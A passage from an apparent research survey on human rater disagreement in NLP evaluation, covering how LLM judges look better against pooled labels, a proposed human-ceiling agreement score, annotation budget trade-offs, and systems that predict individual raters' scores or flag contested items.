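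In an extreme case, two people label a large set of pairs, and a researcher keeps only the pairs they disagree on. Their agreement on those pairs is zero. Any third person must side with one of them on every pair, so that person agrees with each of them half the time on average. The third person then seems much more reliable than the other two, even if all three are equally good.

He and colleagues found this effect in the code summaries. On summaries where all three raters gave different scores for coverage of the code, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java programs and 0.41 for Python programs. The held-out raters' alphas were 0.02 and −0.02. The judge's lead was 0.43 in both languages, which looks like strong evidence that it handles difficult cases better than people do.

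The researchers then replaced the model with each of the three human raters in turn, counting a summary as contested if the other two raters disagreed, and averaged the results. The human judge led the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, with the same two raters as the reference, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30. We can therefore infer little about the model's ability from its original lead, since an ordinary rater in the same position gets a larger one.

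The commit messages have six raters, which allows a cleaner test. On the 200 messages whose explanations divided the raters most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, compared with 0.40 between individual raters. Holding out one rater at a time raised the human figure to 0.57. He and colleagues then used three raters to identify the contested messages and only the other three to compare GPT-4 with people. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 over all 20 ways of dividing the raters.

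GPT-4 may still have a slight edge on these messages. When the researchers treated it as a seventh rater and compared it with each person separately, it led by a statistically significant 0.07. That comparison has no pooled label, but it still uses messages selected because the same people disagreed about them. In another check, the researchers held out one person and used the other five people's ratings both to select the messages and to set the label for scoring GPT-4 and the held-out person. The held-out person led by 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.12.

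Selecting items on which raters agree also distorts results, but in people's favour. If a researcher keeps only messages that all six raters scored identically, human agreement has to be 1. When five raters were used to select the messages and the sixth was held out, human agreement fell to 0.93 on whether a message describes the change and 0.76 on whether it explains the reason. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than people on both, so selection doesn't fully explain why it does worse on clear messages.

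He and colleagues repeated the main tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several judging agents. None was consistently better than the judges from the original studies. On the code summaries where all the raters gave the same coverage score, the five newer judges had alphas between 0.52 and 0.68.

### Reducing the comparison to one score

Developers who compare many judges often want a single number. He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement, which is 0 for a judge that assigns scores at random and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to each other. For each item, let C be the average distance between raters, D the judge's average distance from them, and R the expected distance of a random score. The item's weight w is R − C, or 0 if that is negative. The score is

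Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

The weights make contested items count for little. Among the commit messages, the half whose explanation raters disagreed about most received 17% of the total weight.

With only two labels, the effect is stronger. Suppose "same" and "different" are equally common, so R is 0.5, and five raters label each pair. A unanimous pair has a C of 0 and a weight of 0.5. On a pair that splits four to one, four of the ten possible pairings of raters disagree, so C is 0.4 and the weight is 0.1. On a pair that splits three to two, C is 0.6 and the weight is 0, so the judge's labels on these most contested pairs don't affect the score.

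It can also exceed 1 for an unimpressive reason. Take one unanimous pair and one that splits four to one, and a judge that sides with the majority on both. Its distances are 0 and 0.2, so its score is

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 1.08

The judge agrees with the raters more than they agree with each other only because it never gives the minority verdict. He and colleagues warn that a score above 1 does not necessarily mean more accurate judgments. They recommend also reporting separate results for each level of agreement. This is sensible, because a developer would learn almost nothing from the score alone about how a judge treats "1945" and "September 1945".

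### What carries over to judging equivalence

Neither study covered judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing. But the advantage of being scored against a pooled label and the effect of selecting contested items both follow from arithmetic, so they will also occur when raters choose between "same" and "different".

A judge compared with the majority of several raters can seem to do better than people compared with each other, even if it is no better than they are. The size of this lead depends on how much people disagree. In Bulian and colleagues' data on marking answers, two ratings of the same answer differed 8% of the time. If three people rated each answer independently, the lead could be at most about three percentage points. For the interview exchanges, an alpha of 0.32 with evenly mixed labels implies that two raters agreed about 66% of the time, while a rater matched the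 majority of the others 71% of the time. A judge no better than a typical rater would therefore seem to lead people by about five points. DAFE's kappa of 0.927 also measures agreement with the majority of three raters, so it doesn't show how the panel compares with a person. For that, we would need to know how well a fourth rater matches the same majority.

It is less clear how far the results on forced choice apply to judgments of equivalence. Three of the 11 tasks that Guerdan and colleagues used involve inference between sentences, including SNLI and MNLI, the closest of their tasks to equivalence. In one comparison on SNLI, selecting a judge by Cohen's kappa with the forced labels led to the same choice as testing performance directly, so the usual check doesn't always fail. That comparison assumed that people's forced answers were also their complete response sets, the assumption most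 favourable to the usual check.

Their simulation also leaves out the most common kind of doubt in these datasets, which is between "entailment" and "neutral". The raters of the legend, parachute and Sir James pairs split almost entirely between those two labels. For SNLI and MNLI, they assumed that some people who chose "contradiction" would have accepted "entailment", but left every "neutral" vote unchanged. VariErr NLI would allow a more realistic test because its four raters could give a pair several labels. Researchers could check judges against those sets of labels instead of simulated ones, though only for inference in one direction.

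Testing a judge directly on equivalence would require more raters per pair than most datasets have. Seven would be enough. Three would decide which pairs are contested. Researchers would then compare each of the other four with the majority label of the remaining three, and compare the judge with those same majorities. Using three raters avoids ties, since there are only two labels. If the raters and the judge also listed every label they considered reasonable, researchers could see whether a low score came from a different reading of the answers or from a different habit when forced to choose one label.

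## Predicting how people will disagree, and what it costs

Seven raters per pair may be enough to test a judge, but they give only a rough idea of how opinion divides on any one pair. If a share p of all readers would say "same", the share in a random panel of n raters has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This is the typical gap between the panel's share and the true one. For an evenly split pair, it is 0.25 with four raters and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many raters. The table shows the choices for a project that can afford 2,000 judgments, as many as the scored Quora pairs received:

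| Raters per pair | Standard error on an evenly split pair | Chance that all of them agree anyway | Pairs covered by 2,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 500 |
| 25 | 0.10 | almost 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.05 | almost 0 | 20 |

A dataset builder could save money by asking four people about every pair and adding raters only where the four disagree. This would miss an eighth of the pairs on which readers split evenly and 41% of those on which they split 80 to 20.

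### Many pairs or many raters

Whether it is better to have a few raters label many pairs or many raters label a few pairs depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose they want the average share of "same" verdicts across a whole collection. Half the pairs have a true share of 0.9, and the other half have a true share of 0.1. With 2,000 judgments, one rater on each of 2,000 pairs gives a standard error of about one percentage point. A hundred raters on each of 20 pairs gives about nine points, because 20 pairs are too few to represent the collection well.

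Two raters per pair are enough to estimate the average amount of disagreement, because the share of pairs on which they differ is a fair estimate of how often any two raters would differ. But this average doesn't show which pairs raters tend to disagree about, and a model that predicts the spread of ratings for individual pairs can't learn much from two ratings each.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) is an example of thin labelling. It paid crowd workers to check explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to, and it assumed that each input had one true answer. For most budgets, one or two workers per input gave the lowest error, depending on how the researchers combined the votes. They chose two workers and 90 inputs for each explanation, which cost about $0.70.

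*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) comes closer to recommending the opposite. It simulated repeated evaluations while allowing for differences between raters, and found that this made results less statistically significant, so researchers needed larger budgets. Collecting more responses per item and using measures that compare whole distributions of responses were both efficient ways to reach significance. These findings are compatible with the neuron study, because an extra vote only rechecks the same answer when every input has one true answer, but adds information about how responses vary when raters really differ.

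The number of judgments can be large even when the question is only which of two models people prefer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the rule

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is how far the win rate is from 50%. In its example, one model wins 56% of 50 trial comparisons, so δ is 0.06 and a proper test needs about 731 judgments. With a budget of 500, failing to find a difference wouldn't show that the models are equally good. The trial itself is a shaky guide, however. Its standard error is 0.07, which is larger than the margin it measured. If the true margin were 0.03, the test would need about 2,900 judgments.

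An LLM judge can reduce the number of human reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates the reduction and finds that the judge's ratings help even if they predict human ratings only modestly well. But the method doesn't account for inconsistent human raters, so it helps little with pairs of answers that a second reviewer would judge differently.

### Predicting four Quora raters

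A system that could predict the spread of ratings would reduce the need for large panels. The 2025 competition that supplied the alien pair is the most direct test of this for equivalence. The four raters had scored 500 Quora pairs. Teams got 400 of them for training and 50 for development, and the organisers kept 50 for the test.

The table shows results from Leonardelli and colleagues. The first measure is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of scores. The second is the average error in predicting each rater's score, as a share of the scale's ten-point range. Lower is better for both.

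| System | Distance from the spread | Error for individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| twinhter | 0.983 | 0.080 |
| DeMeVa | 1.120 | 0.134 |
| Opt-ICL | 1.200 | 0.119 |
| Always the commonest spread or score | 3.231 | 0.362 |
| Random guesses | 3.350 | 0.367 |

The best system was off by about 0.8 points when predicting an individual rater's score, while always guessing the most common score was off by 3.6. The organisers counted the top three systems as tied at predicting the spread of scores, because the differences between them could be due to chance, but twinhter was significantly better than the other two at predicting individual raters' scores.

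All three systems predicted each rater's score and then combined the predictions into a spread. twinhter is a fairly small model based on BERT. Its developers made each rating a separate training example containing the text and information about the rater, so the model could learn that the same pair gets different scores from different people.

Opt-ICL, which ranked first overall in the competition across four datasets, relies mainly on examples. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on more than 40 other datasets, many of which recorded human variation, and then on the competition's data. To predict a rater's score for a new pair, they showed the model about 35 of that person's earlier scores and explanations, then the pair. The model gave a probability for each of the eleven possible scores, and they submitted the median, which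 minimises the expected error if the probabilities are right.

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used existing models, including GPT-4o, without further training. They gave each model ten examples from the rater, chosen either for their similarity to the new pair or to match the rater's usual mix of scores. Adding the rater's explanations to the matched set reduced GPT-4o's distance from 1.25 to 1.12.

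### What the predictions depended on

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of Opt-ICL | Distance from the spread | Error for individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.20 | 0.119 |
| One example from the rater instead of about 35 | 2.27 | 0.216 |
| No demographic information | 1.17 | 0.122 |
| No extra training of either kind | 1.21 | 0.129 |
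| No extra training, 1-billion-parameter model | 3.24 | 0.308 |

The rater's own examples and a large enough model mattered most. The training made little difference on the Quora pairs but helped on the competition's larger datasets.

Other teams did predict ratings better with information such as nationality, but that isn't strong evidence that nationality shapes how people judge paraphrases. In a dataset with four raters, a combination of age, gender and nationality can identify a single rater, so a system may simply learn how that person scores. twinhter's developers found that such information helped more in datasets with few raters, which fits this explanation.

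The models could also imitate quite specific habits. One rater often gave 0 to pairs that other people scored below 0. Ignatev and colleagues found that the models copied this, and never predicted 0 for two raters who rarely used it. But the models also tended to predict agreement on items that looked straightforward yet divided people. In an item from another of the datasets, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the raters thought the reply was ironic.

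These results are encouraging, but 50 test pairs with four raters each provide only 200 scores. All four raters also appeared in the competition's training data, so 0.983 is the distance from their opinions, not from those of Quora's users in general.

### Strictness as a stable habit

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues used the same 500 pairs to study whether each rater's behaviour is consistent enough to learn. They trained a simple classifier to recognise which of the four raters had written a score and explanation. It was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and always right when it had ten or more annotations by the same person. On the VariErr NLI data, which also has four raters, it was right 56.5% of the time from one annotation and about 96% from 50.

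They then trained small language models to imitate each rater, using 300 pairs for training and 100 for the test. In the first stage, a model learned from the rater's own scores and explanations. In the second, it learned to prefer that rater's response to another rater's response to the same pair, using only cases where the two scores were no more than one point apart. The second stage made the imitations easier to recognise but barely changed how well they predicted scores. The average error went from 1.48 to 1.49 points for one model and from 1.54 to 1.47 for another. A much larger model that was given 50 examples and a written profile of the rater, but no training, had an error of 1.42. All of these errors are well above twinhter's 0.8, so twinhter's result may be hard to repeat on other pairs, though its larger training set may also have helped.

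Stable rating habits could be a reason either to keep the spread in scores or to correct for it. If one rater is simply stricter than the others, a dataset builder can subtract each person's average score. The remaining spread would be smaller and probably more informative.

This correction can't remove the disagreement over the alien pair, whose lowest and highest scores are eight points apart. The scores of any two of the four raters differ by at most 4.17 points on average, so their average scores can't be further apart than that. Subtracting each rater's average would still leave a gap of at least 3.8 points.

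The explanations suggest that the raters differ partly because they use different criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, one rater compares exactly what each question asks for, and another mostly considers whether the questions share a topic. A third weighs shared phrases against differences in detail and sometimes disregards wording that looks like a template. The fourth asks whether both questions would lead to the same answer. Some of what looks like strictness may therefore come from the raters interpreting their task differently. This supports the view that the question put to raters needs to be more precise, and a single adjustment per rater would hide the problem.

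A rater's consistent habit is worth keeping only if someone would want to use the criterion behind it, since a rater can also misread the instructions consistently. For deciding which Quora questions to merge, whether they would get the same answer seems a more useful criterion than whether they share a topic. If a dataset stores each rater's scores and explanations, users can choose which criterion to use or subtract the raters' averages themselves.

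Modelling four raters in this way takes less than an hour of training per stage on one processor, but more raters require more computation. A single shared model that was given only the rater's identity distinguished between the raters less well. A new rater also has no past scores for a model to learn from. Opt-ICL's results suggest that a few dozen scored examples per person would help considerably, but these still have to be collected.

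### A model's own variation as a warning

Using a model's own uncertainty to predict where people disagree would be cheaper still, because nobody would need to collect examples from raters. One possible measure of that uncertainty is the probability the model gives each label. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (*Lost in Inference*, 2024) compared these probabilities with the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 raters per item. They tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families, before any training as chatbots. Larger models came closer to the distribution of the raters' votes, a trend that an earlier study by Nie and colleagues had not found. But even the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, differed from the raters much more than two groups of raters differed from each other.

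Madaan and colleagues also looked at 40 of that model's errors on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one item, a speaker says "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the second sentence calls annexing Cuba a great idea. The model's answer was "neutral", which 31 of 100 raters also chose, while the other 69 chose "contradiction". A strong model's errors may therefore help find contested pairs. The probabilities are harder to interpret, because 0.5 can reflect either a predicted split among people or uncertainty about what they would say.

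Another possible sign that people will disagree is how much a model's explanations vary. Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, tested this on 2,750 short answers by school students, each marked by two people. For each answer, GPT-4 wrote six explanations of the mark it would give. The researchers grouped the explanations by meaning and calculated their semantic entropy.

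The entropy was only weakly related to how far apart the two human marks were. The correlation was 0.17, which means that entropy accounted for about 3% of the variation in disagreement. As a way of picking out answers with strong disagreement, it had an AUROC of 0.598, where 0.5 is chance. Results also varied by subject:

| Subject | Correlation between entropy and human disagreement |
|---|---|
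| Biology | 0.218 |
| English | 0.206 |
| English language arts | 0.010 |
| Science | −0.001 |

With only two markers, any predictor looks worse than it is, because two people can agree by chance on an answer that would divide a larger group. Suppose half the answers are clear and the other half split markers evenly between two marks. A perfect predictor of which answers are divisive would then have a correlation of only 0.58 with the recorded disagreements and an AUROC of 0.83. GPT-4's entropy still did far worse than that.

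Entropy sometimes failed to predict whether the human markers would disagree. For one answer about an experiment on plastics, GPT-4 gave essentially the same explanation every time, so the entropy was 0, but the markers disagreed. For an answer comparing koalas and pandas, the explanations varied widely although the markers agreed, perhaps because several good reasons supported the same mark. Iyer and colleagues suggest using entropy to choose answers for human review. That may be worthwhile in biology, but in science it would have been no better than choosing at random. They also didn't compare entropy with simpler signs of disagreement, such as how much GPT-4's marks varied.

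Variation in explanations seems more useful when a system also learns from human labels. In the 2025 competition, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos generated 128 explanations for each VariErr NLI item and grouped them by meaning. They combined the entropy scores with embeddings of the text to predict the spread of labels. Leonardelli and colleagues report an average distance of 0.308, compared with 0.595 for always predicting the most common spread. This result tied for first place with twinhter's 0.233, but the test set again had only 50 items.

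That system used far more explanations than Iyer and colleagues did, and its training data included labels from the same four raters as the test, so its results don't show that entropy works well by itself. A developer would also have to pay for 1.28 million generated explanations to cover 10,000 pairs. Asking 100 people about each pair would probably cost much more, since it would take a million human judgments.
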